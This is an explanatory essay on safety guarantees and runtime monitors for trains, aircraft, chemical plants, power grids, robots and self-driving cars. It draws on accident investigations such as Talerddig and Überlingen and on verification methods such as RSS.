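Suppose the car is approaching the one in front at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every second. Its controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². In the next second, the gap would shrink by 11 m and the closing speed would rise to 12 m/s, after which braking would take another 14.4 m. The car would need 25.4 m in total, so the monitor accepts the proposal if the gap is 30 m but rejects it if the gap is 25 m. At 25 m, the car can still fall back on full braking, which needs only 10 m from its present speed.

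ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks whether the surroundings match the model. If the car in front brakes, the gap shrinks faster than the model allows and the monitor raises an alarm, but this may be too late. Suppose the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², stopping in 25 m. The car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and needs 90 m to stop. If the gap is 30 m, the rear car will hit the front car even if both brake at the same instant.

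Engineers can also use the monitor's condition before the controller enters service. Teuber and colleagues turn the condition into a specification for a neural network and use a verifier to check whether the network satisfies it in every state that the safety proof covers. If it does, the network would never trigger the monitor, and the proof applies to it with no time limit. This method combines network verification with the earlier proofs about motion and avoids the gap in the Reluplex results.

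Braking distance depends on the square of speed, but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the braking condition with linear ones and use exact reasoning where the approximation leaves a possible counterexample. For networks that give vertical collision avoidance advice, they proved safety in some scenarios and found complete sets of counterexamples in others. Engineers could retrain the networks on those counterexamples or add a fallback for those cases.

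### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The best-known guard of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and then pulls up at about 5 g.

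The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take if it started now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the path clears the ground by enough, the pilot keeps control. When the margin is almost gone, the system flies the manoeuvre and then hands control back.

For example, an aircraft diving at 45° and 250 m/s loses about 450 m of height in a 5 g pull-up. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll first, it loses about 350 m more. The system has to calculate the height loss for the aircraft's actual speed and attitude, because a fixed minimum height would be too low for some dives and far too high for others.

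The bound has to be tight because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The developers therefore ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They treated a recovery as a nuisance if it started while a competent pilot might still be about to pull up. In flight tests, pilots generally recovered on their own before the last 1.5 seconds, so an automatic recovery that started later did not disturb them. In the example, a 1.5-second margin adds about 265 m to the height at which the system acts. A five-second margin would add nearly 900 m and interrupt many manoeuvres that were under control.

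By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. These saves are strong evidence that the system works in the kind of accident it was designed for. But the developers relied mainly on simulations and flight tests, not on a proof like the one for trains, and a count of saves does not show how often the system fails when it is needed.

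### What the guard depends on

With a guard, the safety proof has to cover the parts around the controller instead of the controller itself. The guard's model must be valid, because the checker's predictions depend on it. If the F-16's terrain map doesn't include a new radio mast, for instance, the recovery path could lead straight into it.

The fallback must also work from every state the checker permits. An F-16 flying too slowly cannot pull 5 g, so a prediction that assumed 5 g would start the recovery too late. The reactor would have the same problem if deposits on the pipes weakened the cooling and the switch did not allow for it.

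Finally, the controller must have no way to reach the actuators (the brakes, valves or control surfaces) except through the monitor. If a neural network could open a reactor's feed valve directly, or change the monitor's limits, the proof about the monitor would no longer guarantee safety. Engineers deliberately left such a path open in the F-16, where the pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off, because the pilot may have information the system lacks. The guarantee therefore does not cover a conscious pilot who wrongly overrides the system or switches it off.

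### A learned controller in a chemical plant

In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run part of a working chemical plant for 35 days. It controlled valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had previously adjusted these valves by hand because conventional automatic methods could not control them adequately. The controller had to maintain product quality and a suitable liquid level while making good use of waste heat.

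The companies say they trained the learned controller on a simulator of the plant, compared its behaviour with past operating data, and then connected it through the plant's existing control system. They did not present a proof about the controller, so protection came from engineers' checks before the trial and from the conventional equipment around the controller during it. Interlocks like those described earlier can shut off a feed or a heat source whether the valve settings came from a person, a formula or a neural network.

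The trial showed that a learned controller can do useful work in a real plant for several weeks, but it was too short to provide much evidence about rare emergencies. If a plant's cooling fails once in ten years, the chance of a failure during any particular 35 days is about 1 per cent.

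## When protected systems fail, which assumption gives way?

A 35-day trial tells us little about rare emergencies, but accident investigators reconstruct them in detail. In each of five accidents between 2002 and 2025, the system had some protection, but an assumption that people had relied on turned out to be false. These failures are of four kinds: a physical parameter has the wrong value, the model leaves out a mechanism, people respond differently from how the designers expected, or an organisation makes a decision that removes conditions the protection needs.

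| Accident | Failed assumption | Main kind of failure | Was there a formal proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talerddig, 2024 | The rails give enough grip for normal braking | Wrong physical parameter | No, only a risk assessment |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Generators and other equipment keep the voltage down | Wrong physical parameter | None reported |
| T2 Laboratories, 2007 | Only the intended reaction releases much heat | Missing mechanism | No |
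| Überlingen, 2002 | Both crews follow their advisories | Human response | None for ACAS X until 2015 |
| Washington, 2025 | The helicopter route stays clear of landing aircraft | Institutional decision | Only for situations where the system gives an advisory |

As far as the investigations show, none of these accidents contradicts a theorem. Most of them also involved more than one kind of failure.

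### Rails too slippery for the brakes

On 21 October 2024, a passenger train in mid Wales failed to stop at Talerddig in a passing loop, a short stretch of double track on a single-track line. It ran 1,080 m past its stopping point and hit an oncoming train, and one passenger died. ETCS was supervising the train and had applied the full service brake and then the emergency brake well before the stopping point. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found no fault in the brakes (*Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys*, 2026). The wheels slid because the rails were slippery, probably from a recent shower and a thin layer of crushed leaves.

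When the emergency brake came on, the train was travelling at 80 km/h and had about 500 m left. On good rails, its brakes slow it at about 0.88 m/s², so it would have needed 281 m to stop. In the loop it slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s², so it needed 633 to 851 m.

The force that slows a train cannot exceed its weight multiplied by the coefficient of friction between wheel and rail. To brake at 0.88 m/s², or 9 per cent of gravity, the train needed a coefficient of at least 0.09. RAIB estimated from simulations that the peak coefficient on the approach was 0.06. This would allow 0.59 m/s² at best, and less when the wheels slide. Such conditions are common, and the railway industry's manual gives 0.05 to 0.09 as typical of damp autumn mornings.

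Beyond the loop, the coefficient fell to about 0.035 and the line descended at 1 in 56. Gravity pulled the train forwards about as hard as the brakes held it back, so the train stopped slowing down. In the formula for freight trains, this is the case where b equals s and the stopping distance is not finite.

Trains of this type rely on sand to restore grip on slippery rails. The automatic sander delivered none, probably because of an electrical fault, and the driver did not use a separate emergency sander. In the simulations, the train would have stopped at its stopping point or very slightly beyond it if the automatic sander had worked at the lowest permitted rate.

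The people who designed the signalling knew that adhesion varies. According to a 2010 project document, allowing for every level of adhesion would have made the system too conservative in normal use, so drivers would have to adapt when the rails were very slippery. The designers chose a tight bound. If ETCS had always assumed a deceleration of 0.3 m/s², trains travelling at 80 km/h would have had to start braking about 820 m before every stop, even on dry summer days.

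However, other decisions relied on the bound regardless of rail conditions. Railways normally keep 180 m of track clear beyond a stop signal in case a train overruns. The project received permission to keep only 81 m clear at Talerddig, because ETCS was supposed to prevent longer overruns. A seven-page risk assessment for the whole line quoted a maximum rate of two exceedances of permitted speed or distance per billion train-hours, but did not consider the slippery descent beyond this loop.

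Another 99 m of clear track would not have stopped the train, which passed its stopping point at 54 km/h. But RAIB suggests that a detailed assessment might have led the railway to slow approaching trains or lengthen the clear section further.

### Voltage control that fell short

Equipment also delivered less than expected in the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off about 31,500 MW of demand. It was the first known blackout caused by excessive voltage, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (2025).

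Generators can help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power. But protective equipment disconnects a generator if the voltage gets too high, and the grid then loses that help. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten power stations each lower the local voltage by 1 per cent of its nominal value and disconnect above 110 per cent. At 109.5 per cent, all ten stay connected. If one disconnects for another reason, the voltage rises to 110.5 per cent and the other nine disconnect too.

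The association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), blames a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators. pv magazine reports that several conventional generators failed to meet their reactive power requirements, and that staff switched important voltage control equipment by hand, which slowed the response.

A convex restriction like the one described earlier might not have revealed the danger. It could prove that an operating point respected every limit if each generator absorbed its required share, but the proof would not apply if any absorbed less.

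Industry associations also say that renewable generators were not legally allowed to take part in voltage control at the time, according to a statement carried by Strategic Energy Europe. The associations have an interest in deflecting blame from their members, but Spain did change the relevant procedure in June 2025, and pv magazine reports that the expert panel assigned part of the responsibility to the regulatory framework.

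### A second reaction

At Talerddig and in Iberia, the equations included the relevant quantity, but people relied on the wrong value. T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Florida, had missed an entire reaction. On 19 December 2007, its reactor exploded while the company was making a petrol additive, killing four employees and injuring 32 people. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, concludes that the company did not recognise that the process could run away.

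The intended reaction released heat, which a cooling system removed. When the board tested the recipe, it found a second heat-releasing reaction that started above 390 °F (199 °C), only slightly above the normal production temperature (PCI Magazine, *CSB Releases Final Report on T2 Laboratories Explosion*). The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* identifies the second reaction as decomposition of the solvent, violent enough to damage the test cells beyond repair.

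If the model included only the intended reaction, the formula for the adiabatic temperature rise would give too low a limit for the reactor, even if the calculation were correct. Suppose the mixture is at 180 °C when cooling fails and the intended reaction can heat it by another 30 °C. The formula then gives a maximum of 210 °C. But the solvent starts to decompose at 199 °C, and the temperature keeps rising past 210 °C.

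To correct this, the company needed to heat a small sample in a laboratory and observe the result. More careful work on the known reaction's constants would not have helped. CSB also criticised the equipment, because a single fault could disable the cooling, and the pressure relief system was too small for a runaway reaction.

### Two instructions at once

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU). Both aircraft had a working traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS coordinates its advisories so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. It issued a descend advisory to the Boeing's crew and a climb advisory to the Tupolev's crew.

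At about the same time, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany 2002*. The two aircraft had been at 36,000 ft, and they collided at 34,890 ft because both were descending. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 ft below it. Doing the opposite of the coordinated advisory was therefore much worse than ignoring it would have been.

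The proofs about ACAS X came more than a decade later and would not have covered this encounter, because they assume that the pilot complies. According to BFU's report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, TCAS itself similarly allows for only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. The system therefore needed unambiguous instructions for crews.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international rules on responding to TCAS advisories ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company, Skyguide, for its training and safety management. According to DW, Russian officials maintained that their pilots were expected to weigh the advisory against the controller's instruction. On that view, the Tupolev's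 crew followed their training, and the designers' assumption that every crew would put TCAS first was false.

*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning, a near-collision between two airliners over Japan in January 2001. A trainee controller also contradicted a TCAS advisory in that incident, but the pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision.

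### A route beside the runway

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was about to land and was too low for TCAS to issue climb or descend advisories. The ACAS X theorems depend on those advisories.

Other arrangements had to keep the aircraft apart, mainly the position of the helicopter route and the pilots' ability to see each other. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, its failure to review such routes regularly, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

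A wrong measurement made matters worse. The helicopter's altimeter probably led its crew to think they were 100 ft lower than they were, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The helicopter was above its route's maximum altitude when the aircraft collided. A 100 ft error equals the entire vertical separation in the ACAS X safety specification. Michigan Public calls the error an instrument failure, but the NTSB refers to error tolerances and recommends that the Army tell its pilots how large an error the design allows in an altimeter that is otherwise fit to fly.

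The NTSB recommends fitting ACAS X to both new and existing airliners. It also asks the FAA to study whether ACAS X could safely give advisories at lower altitudes. The second recommendation matters more for this kind of accident, because replacing TCAS with a better system would not help at altitudes where neither gives advisories.

### Could a monitor have raised the alarm in time?

A runtime monitor is useful only if it detects the false assumption early enough and the fallback does not depend on the same assumption. The five accidents differ widely in both respects.

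At Talerddig, nothing revealed the poor grip until the train braked hard. The rails had enough grip for the driver's first, light brake applications, which required a deceleration of only about 0.29 m/s². About a second after full braking began, onboard equipment detected that the wheels were sliding, with more than 600 m still to go. But ETCS could respond only with more braking, and on this train the emergency brake is no stronger than the full service brake.

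Sand would have been a real fallback. RAIB simulated what would have happened if somebody had used the emergency sander at different moments:

| Emergency sander used | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| When ETCS applied the emergency brake | Train stops just past its stopping point |
| On passing the stopping point | Train stops just past the end of the loop |
| On leaving the loop | Train stops about 720 m past its stopping point |
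| 75 seconds after passing the stopping point | Collision at about 14 km/h instead of 39 km/h |

The driver expected the grip to improve and said they had not thought of using the sander. A monitor that automatically released the sand when the emergency brake came on would probably have prevented the collision.

Staff had also tested the automatic sander the day before, by pressing a button and watching sand come out. The button's circuit bypassed the two components that investigators later found to be faulty, so the test could succeed even when the sander would not work in service. Such a fault could go undetected for up to two weeks, until the next more thorough inspection.

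At Überlingen, TCAS could have compared the Tupolev's descent with its own advisory to climb. Eight seconds before the collision, it told the Tupolev's crew to increase their climb, but it never reversed the Boeing's advisory to descend. A later version, TCAS 7.1, can reverse an advisory if two aircraft keep converging because one crew isn't following its advisory. A reversal even eight seconds before the collision might have been just enough to prevent it. If the Boeing's pilots had responded in three seconds and then pulled up at g/3, as the ACAS X proofs assume for a changed advisory, their aircraft would have been 134 ft above its original path at the time of the collision. A reversal ten seconds earlier would have left a much larger margin.

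Spain's grid operators had no such monitor. According to pv magazine, they could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the system needed. A monitor should have displayed this shortfall before the first generators disconnected, because 90 seconds is very little time for people to diagnose a cascade and switch equipment by hand.

T2's operators reported trouble with the cooling about ten minutes before the explosion, but there was no second cooling system to turn on. Several near-misses in earlier production, mentioned in ISHN's *Owners' engineering educational gap contributed to 2007 fatal explosion and fire*, had already provided better evidence of the problem.

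For the Washington collision, the most useful monitor would have counted close encounters between helicopters and landing aircraft over months or years. An alarm in the last seconds would have had to reach two crews and a busy control tower, but the route's dangers were visible in safety data long before the accident, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The count could have shown that the route did not keep helicopters and landing aircraft apart, and the FAA could have moved the route.

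### How often does protection work?

The five cases are a biased sample because they were chosen for having failed. Nobody investigates the millions of journeys on which the brakes stopped the train. To judge a protection system, we need accident counts and traffic volumes from before and after its introduction.

British railways provide one of the clearer comparisons of collisions before and after automatic protection. Between 1989 and 1999, at least seven fatal collisions happened after a train passed a stop signal: at Purley, Bellgrove, Newton, Cowden, Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove. By the end of 2003, the railways had installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically brakes trains that pass a protected signal showing stop or approach it too fast. At the old rate, there would have been about 13 more such collisions by October 2024. There was one, at Talerddig,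 on a line that uses the European Train Control System (ETCS) instead of TPWS.

Newswav's *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* calls Talerddig Britain's first fatal crash involving multiple trains in more than 25 years. The article overlooks the 2001 Great Heck accident, in which a freight train struck a passenger train that had derailed after hitting a vehicle on the track. That accident does not affect the comparison, because no signalling system would have prevented the collision.

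The drop from 13 expected collisions to one is far too large to be luck, particularly as traffic grew over the period. TPWS probably accounts for much of the drop, but not all of it, because the railways also improved driver training and signal layout. TPWS shows that a system can save many lives without a tight verified bound, since it comes with no proof that every train will stop in time.

The same kind of arithmetic casts doubt on the figure of two overruns per billion train-hours. The operator had 24 trains of the type involved at Talerddig. Even if all of them had run on this line day and night from 2011 until the accident, they would have accumulated only about 3 million train-hours. At the quoted rate, the expected number of overruns would be 0.006, so the chance of even one would be about 1 in 170. This overstates the case a little, since we are looking at this line only because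 it had an accident. But the cause of the accident is another reason to doubt the figure, because the assessment assumed that trains would brake predictably whatever the state of the rails.

A clean record can also mislead. T2 had completed 174 batches without an explosion. If the batches were all alike, that record would rule out only explosion rates above about 1.7 per cent per batch, with 95 per cent confidence. T2 ran about 44 batches a year, so its record was compatible with an average of one explosion every 16 months.

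Comparable figures are harder to get for aircraft and grids. Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that a change in their rate could take decades to detect, so close encounters would be a better measure. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define these encounters objectively and publish a database of them. The Iberian blackout was Europe's most significant in more than two decades, according to The Sun, and blackouts on that scale are too rare to tell whether any particular protection has made them less frequent.

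### Do failed assumptions count against a guarantee?

Defenders of formal proof can correctly say that in accidents like these the assumptions fail, not the mathematics. A theorem that a train will stop if its brakes deliver a deceleration of at least b still holds when the brakes deliver less. The distinction also helps engineers identify what to repair. After Talerddig, they needed better sanders and a better treatment of slippery rails, and had no reason to doubt the stopping-distance formula v²/(2b). But these accidents provide no evidence that proofs succeed in practice, since no proof covered the systems that failed.

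Critics can reply that a guarantee is only as reliable as its assumptions. If a theorem rules out an accident while its assumptions hold, the probability of that accident is at most the probability that some assumption fails. Suppose the rails are too slippery on one approach in 1,000, the track data are wrong on one in a million, and the software fails on one in a billion. The guarantee then limits the risk to about one in 1,000, and making the software a thousand times more reliable would hardly change that limit.

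The two views are compatible, but the critics' view matters more for passengers, whose safety depends on the weakest assumption. Defenders can still argue that writing a proof requires people to state their assumptions. Kabra and colleagues' theorem requires b to be greater than s, so anyone who applied it at Talerddig would have had to ask whether the brakes could hold a train on a slippery 1 in 56 descent.

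Stating an assumption is not enough, however. The signalling project's document listed very low adhesion as outside what the system could handle, but RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised how much the safety of the line now depended on working sanders. The project had also used the expected protection from ETCS to justify less clear track beyond the stopping point. This shorter margin made the railway more dependent on the assumption of adequate adhesion, which damp leaves could break in an ordinary autumn.

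## What can stand in for physics when people share the space?

Engineers can measure how much a rail's grip varies, but it is harder for them to predict the limits of what a person will do next. There are some physical limits, because people and vehicles have top speeds, but these are usually too loose to use.

When two cars approach each other on an ordinary two-lane road, a swerve with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² can take one of them 3.5 m, into the middle of the other lane, in about 1.3 seconds. A world model that lets other drivers do anything their cars can do must include this swerve. No car could then pass an oncoming one without breaking the safety specification, so the bound is vacuous. The same problem arose in the aircraft proofs when intruders could manoeuvre freely, and those proofs had to rely on the assumption that the ownship was more agile. That assumption isn't safe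 for cars, so a proof for them needs some other reason why the oncoming driver will stay in lane.

### Why a cautious robot stops moving

The problem is worse in a crowd. A person walking at 2 m/s can reach any point in a 20 m² square room within about three seconds. A robot that takes longer than that to cross the room, and avoids every place where somebody might be, cannot cross while even one person is there. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe.

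Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction of where people will walk would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. People get through crowds because others make room for them, but a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed leaves this out. Each extra person then takes up more of the floor, and a dense enough crowd leaves no gap. For example, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor even if the robot knows their path to the centimetre.

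Trautman therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each person. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by

1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²))

for each pair and each moment, where d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that people normally come to each other, and α lies between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart, and between 0.01 and 0.1 when they are in the same place. Combinations in which people and robot collide therefore become very unlikely, and those in which they make room for each other become more likely.

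He first tested this on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, he gave two planners the same start and destination as a real pedestrian walking through a crowd. One planner's model included cooperation and the other's did not. The table shows averages over the ten runs, with distances in pixels (a person's shoulders are about 13 pixels wide).

| | Path length | Closest approach, average | Closest approach in any run |
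|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 378 | 21 | 11 |
| Planner that expects cooperation | 370 | 23 | 12 |
| Planner that does not | 403 | 28 | 8 |

The planner that assumed no cooperation usually went around the crowd, so its paths were about 6 per cent longer than the pedestrians'. The detours were not reliably safer, and in one run this planner came closer to a person than any of the real pedestrians did.

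The people in the video could not react to an absent robot. The gaps had opened for the real pedestrian, so the test shows only that one planner anticipated those gaps. Trautman then ran a real robot 488 times in a Caltech dining hall at busy periods. At crowd densities of nearly one person per square metre, a version of the cooperative planner that also allowed for people's uncertain destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

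These results are good evidence that robots should expect cooperation, but they don't provide a safety bound. The robot sets off towards a gap that doesn't exist yet and relies on people to open it. If somebody doesn't move, the robot revises its prediction and tries to go round them, but no theorem shows that it will always have enough time.

Standing still has drawbacks too. According to Caltech, passers-by generally ignored a robot that kept moving, but once it paused, some started to harass it, and the crowd that gathered could stop it from moving again. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) adds that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out its position. The train and aircraft proofs assume exact positions.

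### A following distance from the duty of care

Drivers, unlike people in a dining hall, have written rules, and a proof can assume that other drivers obey them. The best-known attempt to do this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

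The methods that stand in for physics on shared roads start by giving up on an absolute guarantee of safety. A car on a busy motorway can be surrounded by other cars, and nothing it does can stop one of them from hitting it. It can't avoid such positions without staying off the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject proving safety by driving a long way without accidents. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers assume that society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

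Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) draws on the duty of care, a principle of tort law that requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers cannot prepare for everything that others might do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst they are likely to meet. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers.

The simplest case is a car that follows another in the same lane. RSS assumes that the front car may brake at any moment, but no harder than B. The following car takes a time ε to respond, and in that time it might even accelerate, by up to A. After that it brakes at b or more. If the follower is travelling at v and the front car at u, the safe distance is

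εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the robot and train rule from earlier. The last is new, and subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, A = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The follower covers 31.5 m before it brakes and reaches 33 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 136 m to stop, or about 168 m in all. The front car stops in 56 m, so the follower has to stay 111 m behind. If the follower can brake at 6 m/s², 66 m is enough.

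The follower brakes less hard than the front car, and in this example it is moving faster from the moment the front car brakes. The gap therefore shrinks until both have stopped, so it is enough to compare where they stop.

How far back the follower must stay depends heavily on how hard we assume the front car can brake:

| Follower brakes at | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Up to 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
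|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 111 m | 123 m | 168 m |
| 6 m/s² | 66 m | 77 m | 122 m |

In the last column, the follower treats the car in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because normal traffic could not flow under it. At 30 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars would carry about 630 cars an hour with gaps of 168 m and about 1,500 with gaps of 66 m, while a busy motorway lane carries around 2,000.

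But many modern cars can brake at about 10 m/s² on a dry road, so 8 m/s² is not a physical limit. If the front car brakes that hard and everything else goes as badly as RSS allows, a car following 66 m behind will be 11 m too close. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the follower will avoid a collision, though it still might, for example if it did not accelerate during its response time, which would save 17 m.

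In the train proof, b was a property of the brakes that engineers could try to measure, whereas B is partly a decision about what drivers may expect of each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that decision, and suggest different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics (2021)* describes RSS as a set of obligations and permissions that allows drivers to be assertive but not aggressive, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

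### From a distance to a rule of conduct

A safe-distance rule must also specify what a car does when it loses that distance, for instance because another car has moved into the gap. RSS defines the situation as dangerous from that moment. During its response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate by more than A. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it must wait.

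The proof divides the journey into stretches. While the distance between the cars is safe, they cannot be touching. When it becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake, so it either gets back to a safe distance or stops without a collision. The same argument then applies to the next stretch. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the rear car, the rear car is not at fault under RSS.

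RSS handles nearby road users one at a time. For each one, the rules may limit the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rules don't require a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind, which could conflict with braking for someone in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* uses KeYmaera X, the program that checked the train proof, to prove that RSS is safe and optimal along the direction of travel. It also turns the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. If code from an unproved version of the model leads to a collision in simulation, that collision is also a counterexample to that version of the model.

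Keeping a safe following distance covers only the first of five rules in RSS. A car must also not cut in recklessly, must not take the right of way unless others give it, and must be careful where it cannot see far. It must also avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

### Checking every lawful move

RSS gives a car rules to follow in particular situations. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that checks each plan just before the car carries it out. The goal is legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

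The verifier calculates a reachable set for each nearby road user, which contains every place that road user could lawfully reach in the next few seconds. The oncoming car from the start of this section may speed up or brake, but its set stays on its own side of the road. The autonomous car's ordinary planner then proposes a path. The verifier accepts it only if it can also find a fail-safe path that branches off the proposed one, avoids all the sets, and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as stopped in a safe place or following another car at a safe distance. If the verifier cannot approve the next proposed path, the car takes the last approved fail-safe path.

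This is close to Black-Box Simplex, with traffic law added to the world model, and it likewise works with any ordinary planner.

The calculation has to be quick. According to Pek, earlier online verifiers were too slow for planners that produce 20 or more new plans a second, and could not guarantee safety beyond the period they looked ahead. *The accident preventers (TUM, 2020)*, from the Technical University of Munich, explains that the researchers replaced detailed models of cars and pedestrians with simpler ones that can move more freely. The resulting sets include everywhere the real road users could lawfully go, and may include more. The software looks three to six seconds ahead.

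Pek and colleagues tested the method on dangerous situations recorded in real city traffic. The car made only safe manoeuvres, even when its ordinary planner ignored other road users. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) also reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. In tests with recorded traffic, he found that the method did not make the car overly cautious.

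These tests show that the calculation is fast enough and that the fail-safe manoeuvres work on a real car. They provide less evidence about how people would behave around such a car, since neither recorded nor simulated road users can become impatient and overtake it. Pek and colleagues conclude that their method could drastically reduce accidents. That also depends on how many accidents involve someone breaking the rules, which their tests did not measure.

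### From "no collision" to "no blame"

Both methods change the safety specification from "no collision" to "no collision for which this car is to blame". This resembles passive safety for robots, under which a robot is not at fault if it is standing still when something hits it.

Supporters can point out that the original specification was impossible to meet, and that drivers already follow the new one. A precise rule also lets investigators check afterwards whether a car kept the required distance. If every driver followed the rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times held, there would be no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and treat it as a sign that the rules are well chosen.

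The benefit is smaller while only some cars follow the rules. Suppose every collision involves two cars and exactly one driver is at fault. An average driver is then at fault in half of their collisions. A car that is never at fault, but is no better than average at avoiding other drivers' mistakes, would still have half as many collisions as an average driver.

In one such case, on 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light. One of them was an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo, and a person in another car was killed. The taxi satisfied any reasonable rule about blame, but that did not prevent the death.

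The last rule of RSS partly answers this objection, because it requires a car to avoid accidents that would be someone else's fault. But the following-distance theorem does not show how often a car can do so. The guarantee covers only accidents the car would cause, so protection from other people's errors still depends on skill and luck.

The assumptions also don't cover everyone. A small child who runs after a ball may be breaking a traffic rule, but no sensible driver would rely on the child to obey it. Engineers can widen the reachable sets to include such behaviour. Pek's tests, for example, included jaywalking pedestrians. But if we assume that every pedestrian may step out at any moment, a car has to crawl past every busy pavement. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 19 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 3 m from 15 km/h.

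The choice of rules also determines who pays after an accident. A manufacturer that sets its own value of B decides how closely its cars may follow others, and may later argue that a driver who braked harder than B was at fault. This is a good reason for regulators to set the values, as Mobileye's own researchers propose.

### How often do people break the rules?

People break some of the assumed rules every day. The UK Department for Transport's speed compliance statistics for 2024, published in 2025, show that roughly four in ten cars exceeded the limit on motorways, and about as many did on 30 mph roads. The figures cover only free-flowing traffic, where drivers could choose their own speed, but speeding is clearly too common to rule out in a proof.

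Speeding matters most at junctions. In three seconds, a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 13 m more than one at 30 mph. If the verifier assumes everyone keeps to a 30 mph limit, the speeding car may end up outside its computed reachable set.

For a car that the sensors can see, the verifier can use the measured speed instead of assuming that the car obeys the speed limit. For a car that might be hidden behind a building, it has to assume a speed some margin above the limit. A margin of 33 per cent would cover the driver at 40 mph but not one at 50 mph, and would make the automated car approach blind junctions more slowly.

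Other violations give no warning. A driver who is about to run a red light may look like one who is about to brake, and a pedestrian may step into the road without any earlier sign. A runtime monitor can detect the violation, but by then the car may have no safe manoeuvre left.

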